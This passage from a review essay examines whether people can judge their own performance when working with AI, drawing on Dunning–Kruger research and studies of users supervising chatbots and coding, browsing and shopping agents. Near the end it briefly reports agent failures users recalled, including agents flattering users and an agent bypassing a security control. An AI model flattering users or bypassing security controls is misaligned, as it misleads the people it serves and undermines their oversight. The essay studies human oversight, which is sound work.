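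Political knowledge is a less clear counterexample than it first seems. *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* (Dolan, 2025) describes work by Alexander Hall and Kevin Smith, who collected data from 1,985 students over 11 semesters. The students averaged about 60% on a 42-question test of American politics and gave themselves modest ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. Taking the test before rating themselves made no significant difference to the ratings. Hall and Smith compared each student's fifth of the class by self-rating with their fifth by score and found no overconfidence. But comparing ranks can't reveal an overestimate that everyone shares, because the average rank is the same on both measures.

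Hall and Smith suggest that people are humble when asked how much they know about a broad subject, but overconfident when asked how they did on a particular test. If so, a user might admit to knowing little about computers and still be too sure about a script they have just checked.

### Are the most able the most overconfident?

In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) propose that overconfidence is useful because it signals ability. Overconfidence harms skilled people less than unskilled people, much as an overconfident expert driver is less likely to crash than an overconfident novice. Confidence can therefore remain a sign of skill even when nearly everyone is overconfident. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they found that more able people tend to be the most overconfident, the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger claim.

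*Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), an article for general readers, describes the method used to reanalyse one of the largest replications of the 1999 experiments, with several thousand participants. The reanalysis started from the idea of sorting people by the score they expected instead of the score they got, so that bad luck on the test can't put anyone in the low-expectation group.

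Sorting people by expectations alone would only reverse the problem. In the unbiased example above, the quarter with the highest self-ratings would place themselves at the 87.5th percentile on average but score around the 61st, so noise would make them look the most overconfident. Dawson and de Meza say they deal with this by modelling the randomness in both scores and predictions. Neither their article nor the university's announcement gives the size of the resulting difference, so it's hard to say how much it should change anyone's mind.

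Luck in a test is noise worth removing because it hides how skilled a person is. Some noise in self-ratings is also worth removing, since people may drag a slider carelessly, but some of it reflects a belief the person really holds at the time. A user who feels unusually sure of herself one day may give an agent access to her server, even though she would have felt less sure a week later. An analysis that averages out such errors could be right about the general link between ability and confidence and still leave out mistakes that matter for supervision.

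### The best evidence for a special deficit

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, built two models of how a sensible person would estimate their own score, and checked which one fitted better. In both, people start with a belief about their ability and update it according to how many answers they think they got right. They can be wrong about each answer. If p is the chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of *believing* the answer is correct is

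(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

where ε is the chance of misjudging an answer. At ε = 0 people always know whether they were right, and at ε = 0.5 they might as well toss a coin. Even at ε = 0, the starting belief pulls low scorers' estimates up, as in Moore and Healy's model. A more optimistic starting belief raises everyone's estimates, and a larger ε makes the estimates depend less on the score.

In one model, ε, the chance of misjudging one's own answer, is the same for everybody. In the other, ε falls as the score rises, which is Kruger and Dunning's theory in mathematical form. The two models predict very similar averages for each quarter of participants, grouped by score, so Jansen and colleagues needed enough people to compare results score by score. They gave online participants the original grammar and logical reasoning questions, or the closest versions they could get, and analysed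 results from 3,515 people in the grammar study and 3,543 in the logic study.

The model with a special deficit fitted better for both grammar and logic, by a margin far too large to put down to chance. The best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score in grammar, and from 0.50 to 0.35 in logic. This is evidence that low performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Regression to the mean is not enough to dismiss it, because the simpler model already produces the same kind of pull towards the middle.

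However, the deficit adds little to the prediction of how people rate themselves. The published figures imply that the simpler model accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's grammar estimates, and adding the deficit raises this to about 9%. For logic, the figure rises from about 4% to 5.5%. High scorers don't seem very perceptive either, with an ε of 0.35. That number isn't a direct count of misjudged answers, since Jansen and colleagues note that changing how firmly people hold their starting beliefs has similar effects.

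The analysis has two weaknesses. The models differ most at the extremes, where there were fewest participants. Skill was also measured by the same test score that people were estimating, so luck in that score could account for some of the difference. Repeating the study with a separate test of skill would help settle this.

### Who would heed a warning?

Suppose a warning tells everyone of below-average skill not to use an agent. In the example with noise and a 15-point shift, about half of the bottom quarter would think they were above average and use the agent. About a fifth of the top quarter would think they were below average and stay away. The warning would do some good, but it would fail with about half of the people it is mainly for. The example assumes that the least skilled have no special deficit in judging themselves. A deficit like the one Jansen and colleagues found would make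 the warning fail somewhat more often.

The explanation matters more when choosing an alternative to self-assessment. If unskilled people can't see their mistakes, asking them to reflect harder on their abilities won't achieve much, but teaching them the subject might. If noise explains most of the pattern, a skilled user's self-rating is also weak evidence, and a confident accountant needs an outside check on her judgement as much as a confident beginner does. The evidence suggests that noise explains most of the pattern and that unskilled people's difficulty in seeing their mistakes explains a smaller part.

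Even Kruger and Dunning didn't expect unskilled people to overrate themselves at everything. Most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an engine. Bad golfers can also see where the ball went, whereas someone with bad grammar needs to know grammar to find the error. Similarly, a user can see that an agent's script crashed, but needs programming skill to find a defect that causes no visible failure.

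People also need to know a little before they can overrate themselves. Dunning told McGill University, for *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (2021), that the effect has more to do with being misinformed than uninformed. Someone who has no idea what the boiling point of mercury is will usually realize they don't know it, but someone who thinks Glasgow is the capital of Scotland won't realize they're wrong. By the same reasoning, a person who has never seen a command line may well take OpenClaw's warning seriously, while a person who once followed part of a tutorial on file permissions is more likely to click "yes".

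## Does working with AI distort people's view of their own performance?

Most of the people in the studies above judged work they had done alone. Someone who answers a question with ChatGPT has to judge a joint result, part of which came from a system whose reliability they can only guess. They might mistake the AI's ability for their own, or they might know who did the work but think the AI is better than it is. The relevant experiments mostly use chatbots and test questions, so they show how people judge what they make with AI and are only indirect evidence of how well people oversee an agent.

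### Twenty law-school problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so the results reflect the AI of that time. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 problems they had solved correctly "using the AI".

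People using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. The comparison group, from Jansen and colleagues' logic study, took the same test unaided and averaged 9.45. ChatGPT therefore raised scores by about 3.5 points, and its users overestimated their scores by about the same amount.

A second study, with 452 people, added a promise of extra money for accurate estimates and a new group who worked without AI.

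| Group | Actual score (out of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

People who worked alone overestimated themselves by just as much (last row), so the overestimates in the other two rows may not come from using AI. In the second study, ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. On average, they judged the size of the help almost perfectly, but added it to an estimate that was already too high. Their confidence in single answers was also about as reliable with ChatGPT as without it. If you pick one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one has the higher confidence about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, while chance would give 50%.

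The AI may still contribute a little to the overestimate. People usually overestimate their performance less when they find a test easier, as Moore and Healy's quizzes showed. ChatGPT made this test much easier, so we'd expect the overestimate to shrink, but it didn't.

The first study also suggests where the error comes from. On average, participants guessed that ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 problems on its own. In 100 runs it averaged 13.65. (Some guesses must have been above 20, which inflates the average, but the 59 people who scored exactly 14 show no sign of this and also averaged 17.7.) So people overrated ChatGPT by about four points, and they didn't think they had improved on it. That makes sense, because 59% of them relied heavily on it, pasting in the questions and accepting the answers with little scrutiny, so estimating their own score was nearly the same as estimating ChatGPT's.

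### What happened to the Dunning–Kruger pattern

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect "ceased to exist" with AI. This conclusion comes from a statistical model, which works as follows. Each person has a skill θ, and their chance of solving a problem is Φ(θ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share. The share of problems they think they solved is

Φ((θ + b) / σ)

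The bias b shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction. The noise σ controls how closely estimates follow skill. At σ = 1, they follow it fully. Above 1, estimates bunch towards the middle of the scale, so weak performers guess much too high, while strong ones guess about right or too low.

In the first study, the ChatGPT users had a lower σ than the unaided comparison group (1.01 against 1.78) and a larger bias (0.45 against 0.23). The table shows what these values imply.

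| Score a person's skill would give | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 14 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Weak performers overestimate themselves in both columns. The main change is at the top, where good performers stop being modest and overestimate too.

The second study supports this less firmly. The noise was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without, with overlapping margins of error, and the biases of the two groups were no longer clearly different. ChatGPT also narrowed the range of scores. In the first study, 114 of the 246 people scored 14 or 15 and nobody scored above 16, which makes it hard to compare the skilled with the unskilled. The lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7, so the classic plot would still show the familiar gap. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI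 may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware, rather than removing the effect. Given how much of the original pattern may be noise, it seems safest to conclude only that doing well with ChatGPT did not stop people from overestimating themselves.

### The same kind of test with newer models

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Explaining Too Much?*, giving 559 people ten problems each. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw a short summary of its reasoning. A third saw a long record of the reasoning, then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The first two groups used GPT-5, which shows only summaries of its reasoning. The third used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that shows its reasoning in full.

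| What people saw | Actual score (out of 10) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.7 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 2.0 |
| Full reasoning, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.4 |

As a share of the test, the first two overestimates are about the same as those with GPT-4o. People's estimates were also almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10, compared with 0.32 and 0.34 in the earlier studies. However, a ten-question test can't distinguish very finely between people's performance.

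This replication has two weaknesses. It had no group without AI, so it can't show that the AI caused the overestimate. The researchers also chose the problems so that both models would get exactly half wrong. If GPT-5 usually does better on such questions, which is likely, even a participant with an accurate view of it would have guessed too high.

Seeing the full reasoning made people perform worse, but they didn't notice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people took a smooth, pleasant exchange as a sign that they were doing well. Those who found the chat more interesting and exciting did overestimate their performance more, and both displays of reasoning made the chat more appealing. But average estimates hardly differed between the groups, so the displays can't have raised people's opinion of their own performance by much.

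### Why people who say they know AI are further off

In the first study, participants who reported more technical understanding of AI on an AI literacy questionnaire were worse at judging their own scores. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

People who claimed more technical understanding gave slightly higher estimates of their scores but didn't score any higher. The correlation between technical understanding and overestimation was weak, at 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, which is about 4% of the variation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on appraising AI critically and using it in practice, had even weaker links to overestimation, and only one of those four correlations was statistically significant.

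Fernandes and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI strengthens people's general tendency to think they are better than average. But they also point out that the questionnaire measured self-reported knowledge. Someone who rates their grasp of AI generously will probably estimate their test score generously too, and that alone could produce the correlation. The follow-up has the same problem because it also relied on self-reports. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI overestimated themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.18).

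If knowledge of AI itself makes people overconfident, a course on how language models work could do harm, but the course may be fine if the pattern only reflects people rating themselves generously. A study that tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it could distinguish between these explanations. Until then, asking users how much they know about AI when they set up an agent would reveal little about who can judge their own results, and might even favour those who judge them less well.

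### Judging whether AI saves time

Programmers who use AI have also misjudged how fast they work. This evidence concerns speed, not supervision, but few other studies have compared experts' beliefs about AI-assisted work with measurements.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

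These developers were skilled and knew the code, but even after months of working both with and without AI, they were wrong about the direction of the effect. One likely reason is that a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Supervisors have a similar problem, since they may never learn about the mistakes they miss.

The slowdown finding does not apply to current tools. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers, though both margins of error include no change. These figures probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and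 between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median answers to three questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Nobody measured the respondents' output, so these answers may be right, but there are some reasons for doubt. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check public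 work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error in everyday tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their prediction for working without AI was close (99 seconds against an actual 94), but they expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds and it took 86. Nearly all of that time was spent writing prompts and reading replies. People seem to forget their own share of the work when they imagine using AI, including reading the reply, which is the part most like supervision.

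Trying AI didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had to use AI for two tasks were then more inclined to think it was the faster way to do easy tasks. They also chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% among people who had started without it.

### Four variables in place of one curve

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) argues that skill and confidence are too few variables to describe how AI affects people's view of their own performance. A popular summary of these findings uses only those two, saying that AI steepens the Dunning–Kruger curve, so that people become overconfident sooner. Without AI, a person's work is a fair sign of their skill, but with AI, a beginner can hand in an expert's essay. Koch therefore tracks four things: the output, the person's understanding, their assessment of themselves, and their calibration.

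Koch argues that AI raises people's output much more than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the output. Their self-assessment therefore rises, while their calibration stays the same or gets worse. Suppose our accountant spends a month having an agent write scripts for her server, and they all run. She may start to think she understands servers, though she still couldn't say what any of the scripts does. Koch expects the problem to be smaller when people have some independent sign of their ability, such as real expertise or outside feedback, so she should be less likely to overrate herself when the agent works on her ledger.

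Koch makes three predictions:

- AI will often improve output more than calibration, especially where work is easy to judge on the surface but the reasoning behind it is hard to inspect.
- Explanations that merely read well will raise confidence more than calibration. Explanations that reveal where the user's reasoning differs from the AI's will improve calibration.
- Tools that finish the task without making the user think will bring larger gains at the time and worse results once the AI is gone.

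The second study with ChatGPT fits the first prediction. Output rose by 3.6 points, self-assessment rose with it, and calibration did not improve. The study doesn't support Koch's stronger remark that the gap between estimate and score widens with AI. That remark relies on the first study and its borrowed comparison group.

The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, 2025) randomly assigned people to see AI advice, which raised their confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. Some of that rise may be justified if the advice improved their answers. The long reasoning in *Explaining Too Much?* didn't significantly raise people's confidence in their answers, but it made them more overconfident because they got more answers wrong. The evidence that design matters is stronger. *Confidence Without Competence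 in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three ways for students to work with a language model. Future-self explanations brought students' perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding, but were also more mentally demanding. Guided hints produced the most learning, so the best design for learning may not be the best for showing people what they don't know.

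Koch's third prediction relies on a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Compared with the control group, students who practised with a plain GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later test without it. A version of the tutor with safeguards for learning largely avoided this harm. Because the experiment came before the prediction, it gives a reason for the prediction but does not test it.

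Koch's paper synthesizes other people's results and contains no new data. Its claim that calibration "stays the same or gets worse" would be hard to refute, because only an improvement would contradict it. The account is most useful as a reminder that a user's good results with an agent are evidence about the output, but very weak evidence about the user's understanding.

### From a joint score to catching mistakes

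People who overestimate what they achieve with AI can still be good at supervising it. Suppose an agent does 20 jobs and gets 14 right. Dana corrects four of the six bad ones and believes that all 20 are now fine, when only 18 are. Eli corrects none and believes, accurately, that 14 are fine. Dana is a much better supervisor than Eli, even though her estimate of the joint result is less accurate.

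A joint score depends on three quantities:

joint score = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

Here a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its mistakes that the user corrects, and s is the share of its right answers that the user changes to wrong ones. Competence to supervise depends mostly on c and less on s. A person can overestimate the joint score by misjudging any of the three. In the first study with ChatGPT, most of the error seems to have come from misjudging a.

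That kind of error still matters, because people who think an agent is nearly always right will check it less. It may also be the easiest to fix. Spitzer and Holstein (2026), in *Believing vs. Achieving*, asked 240 people to decide, case by case, whether to classify someone's income themselves or leave it to an AI. Participants tended to rate the AI's ability higher in particular cases than in general, and information about the AI's performance removed this tendency. But even with more information, participants' prior beliefs about their own general ability continued to influence how they judged themselves in each case.

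The formula also gives a rough measure of supervision in *Explaining Too Much?*, where a was 0.5 by design. People who saw only the answer scored 0.618, so c − s was about 0.24. They must therefore have corrected at least about 24% of the AI's mistakes, on average, even though they overestimated their scores by nearly two points out of ten.

For people who saw the full reasoning, c − s was only about 0.09. They corrected fewer mistakes or spoiled more right answers, but their average estimate was the same to within a hundredth of a point. The comparison is rough, because this group used a different model, whose mistakes may have been harder to spot, and because participants could question the AI further and get a different answer. But it is more relevant to agents than the overestimate itself, because an agent's long, orderly account of what it did could make a supervisor less effective without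 lowering her opinion of her own performance.

Unlike much agent work, law-school problems also give people no way to check their answers against something external. The accountant can open an invoice or run a script on a copy of the ledger, while a participant with a logic puzzle can only reason through it again. Fernandes and colleagues propose comparing questions whose answers people can look up with one click and questions whose answers they can't. That comparison would still measure only the difference between c and s. To measure c by itself, researchers need to know where every mistake is and observe how people respond to each one, which usually means planting the mistakes themselves.

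## Do people know when they have missed an agent's mistake?

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes in a coding agent's work and recorded what 36 programmers did about them. Each programmer used the agent to write six short Python functions, of the kind a gym's booking system needs. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, the code failed the checks that came with the task, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect: it broke one of the written requirements but still passed the checks.

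The introduction warned the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in a task, they could read the code, change it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement.

One programmer did nothing on a final silent-defect task, which left 71 silent-defect tasks to analyse. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%) and missed it or failed to fix it in the other 43. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

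The 79% needs context, because almost anyone seems overconfident if you look only at their failures. If the programmers left the correct code intact and repaired the visible failures, about four in five of all the tasks they finished were right, so someone who felt fairly confident every time was not far wrong on average. But their confidence was little help in choosing which work to reopen, because they were almost as confident about their failures as about their successes. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed a silent defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the last three, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

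Nor did their confidence follow the difficulty of the defect.

| Task | Silent defect | Programmers who fixed it | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
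| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People felt more confident about the class times, where one in twelve fixed the defect, than about the tags, where half did. Because the fix rate varied so much between tasks, the overall rate could easily have been much higher or lower than 39% if the researchers had chosen six different defects.

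### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. People went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, yet most of those tasks still ended in failure.

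In the billing task, for example, suppose a member has an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50. The total should be zero, but the agent's code ignores the refund and gives $50. A programmer who reruns the task's example may see nothing wrong. One who thinks about the requirements and tests a cancelled charge gets false reassurance, because the code handles cancellations correctly. A test with a refund exposes the defect if the programmer realises that $50 is wrong. They then have to correct the code and check it again.

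The researchers traced all 71 tasks through these stages.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | What went wrong in tasks that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the supplied checks alone |
| The programmer made some extra check | 65 | 23 had only a general check |
| The check addressed a risk in the requirements | 40 | 5 tested for a different problem |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 misread the evidence |
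| The programmer recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| The programmer fixed it | 26 | |

Programmers fixed two more defects without a targeted test, for example by reading and editing the code.

In 29 of the 43 failures, the programmer never tested a specific risk. Some also relied on the agent to identify risks, asking it to handle edge cases or write the tests. Another programmer said they assumed the solution was correct once the tests and the supplied check passed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers making the same assumption and also treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

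Programmers who did test a relevant risk fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks, so the hardest part was apparently thinking of what to test. That also helps explain the misplaced confidence. A programmer who never thinks of refunds has no reason to think a refund test is missing, just as Caputo and Dunning's Boggle players had no sense of the words they hadn't found. Our accountant would probably think of refunds at once, even if she couldn't write Python.

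### After feedback and after a visible failure

Halfway through, the programmers saw the results of their first three tasks. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first round. They were no more likely to make an extra check, but when a check produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15. One programmer said that failing a task they thought they had done well on made them suspect a trap.

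Participants' average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. The gap between confidence and success shrank because their work improved. They remained about as poor at recognizing which work was faulty. The experiment had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Programmers may have paid closer attention for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. People seem to have relaxed again after a single success, which Dissanayake and colleagues consider a possible explanation.

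But the 9% is suspiciously low. Programmers fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if their attention had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen back to around that level. The 9% also comes from just six people. The short-lived effect may be real, but the evidence is too weak to justify relying on an agent's last obvious mistake to keep people alert, or assuming that they will stop paying attention after one good result.

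### Self-ratings that carried some information

The programmers' ratings of their own Python skill predicted how well they supervised the agent. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The correlation was 0.34, close to the average of 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found for self-ratings in general. The percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Even the advanced group failed to fix more than two in five defects, so a high self-rating did not justify skipping a second check.

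Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident about their finished work. Programmers gave a more useful warning by calling themselves beginners than by rating their confidence in a particular task. The reverse was true in Moore and Healy's quizzes, where people's doubts about a particular score were informative. The findings may differ because people who miss a defect don't feel that they are guessing. Unlike experience with Python, experience with AI agents was not linked to success.

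Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were also informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings, probably because some people give high ratings to everything. On average, programmers rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they had fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they hadn't. Among the 16 who fixed one defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they fixed.

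Users may therefore do better to ask themselves "Did I check this more carefully than I usually do?" than "Am I sure?" But finding and repairing a bug gives people a good reason to feel thorough, so the feeling may partly be a result of success. Success may also partly explain the difference in time spent. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were stopping to think. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

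### Accepting what looks right

People may also find it easier to confirm that something is right than to see that it is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Every function came with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result doesn't meet a stated condition. Older GPT models wrote the assertions, half of which were wrong. The programmers assumed that the function worked and judged whether the assertion described it correctly.

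Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, since they accepted 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. But they tended to accept too much, approving about 62% of the assertions when only half were correct. A user with the same tendency will rarely reject an agent's good work but will approve a lot of its bad work.

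One of the functions returns each number that two lists have in common, once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The faulty assertion requires two 1s, so it raises an error when the function works properly. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this one-line assertion noticed the problem. Programmers who accepted a faulty assertion took less time on average (97 seconds) than those who caught one (123 seconds).

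Some assertions came with a plain-English explanation, but these didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were more confident than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99) and, if anything, less accurate. This fits Koch's prediction about explanations that merely read well.

Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that Python expertise or programming experience predicted accuracy. This seems to conflict with *Looks Fine to Me*, in which advanced programmers did better, and Kaufman's study had more participants. Perhaps skill helps more when people can experiment with the code than when they have to judge a single line in a survey. It is still uncertain how useful a self-rating of programming skill is, even for supervising programming.

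### A display that removed useful doubt

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes made by Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions and keeps a record of its steps with screenshots. In the last of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong.

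For four of the answers, they saw the usual record. For the other four, they saw a new display that also listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed, with links to the evidence. The researchers prepared these lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

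The published averages make it possible to work out how many wrong answers people caught.

| Measure | Usual record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

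The new display saved people time but did not help them catch more wrong answers. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they used the usual record.

The last two rows matter most for self-assessment. With the usual record, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so they had some sense that they might have missed a mistake. They would have found some of the errors by going back to the answers they felt least sure of. With the new display, that difference in confidence disappeared.

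Each figure for missed errors rests on only 11 judgements, so the change could be smaller than it looks. A plausible reason for it is that a short list of ticks can make a partial check feel complete. People complained that the usual record was long and repetitive, but someone who gives up halfway through it knows they haven't read everything. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also had a prominent sign of success, the passing checks, and their confidence was about the same for good work and bad.

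An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when the display showed that process as a flowchart, and 65% when it listed requirements and assumptions. However, each display came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

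### Agents for payments, bookings and shopping

Most people who install a personal agent won't be checking code. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for simulated everyday jobs, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair and setting an alarm. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. It wrote a plan for each job before starting, and three of the six plans were flawed.

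About half the participants couldn't edit the plans, so their answers show whether they trusted the plans as written. Depending on the job and the group, 79% to 97% of them trusted the flawed plans, and 81% to 97% trusted the sound ones. People seem to have judged the plans mostly by how they looked, and the flawed ones looked as tidy as the sound ones.

Despite a flawed plan, the agent still handled the credit card bill correctly about three times in four. It did worse with a request to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, and the agent never completed both for people who couldn't edit the plan. At the planning stage, between 11% and 20% of these people withheld their trust. Seeing the job carried out raised that to between 44% and 48%, but more than half still trusted a currency exchange with a transaction missing.

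Participants who rated themselves as more experienced with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging which results to trust (a correlation of −0.20). Together with the programming results, this suggests asking people about the subject of the work, such as bookkeeping, rather than about their skill with AI tools.

People can also get a good result without noticing the danger they avoided. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight online tasks themselves and supervised eight more by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and streaming sites, each with one manipulative feature. Only 33% of people working alone avoided pre-selected settings that gave away personal data, compared with 80% of those supervising Operator. But supervisors were less aware of the manipulative features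 overall, because they concentrated on the steps the agent was taking.

The researchers had picked Operator as the most cautious of six agents, and it stopped to ask for confirmation when it reached the pre-selected setting, so the good outcome was due in large part to the agent. A supervisor who sees a session end well could easily take it as proof of their own vigilance, and then switch to an agent that doesn't ask for confirmation.

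Users' memories of past failures are a poor guide too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only about half described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Participants remembered many more when shown written examples. Of the 16 people asked about agents that flatter the user, 13 had encountered one, but nobody had mentioned this unprompted.

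The same users tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing a security control, as the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what people detect, but they suggest that users will underestimate how often their agent has gone wrong, because they will have forgotten some failures and never noticed others.

Laboratory results could understate or overstate how well people supervise agents in ordinary use. One programmer in *Looks Fine to Me* put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and might well have checked a payment from their own bank account more carefully. But participants also had much more reason to be suspicious than a user whose agent has worked well for months, because a third of the tasks had silent defects and the instructions warned that the checks were incomplete. In interviews before the experiment, one person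 said they checked an agent's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. The experiments also lasted only an hour or so and used small, self-contained jobs, so they can't show how people cope with a week of an agent's work across several accounts.

### Noticing a mistake and acting on it

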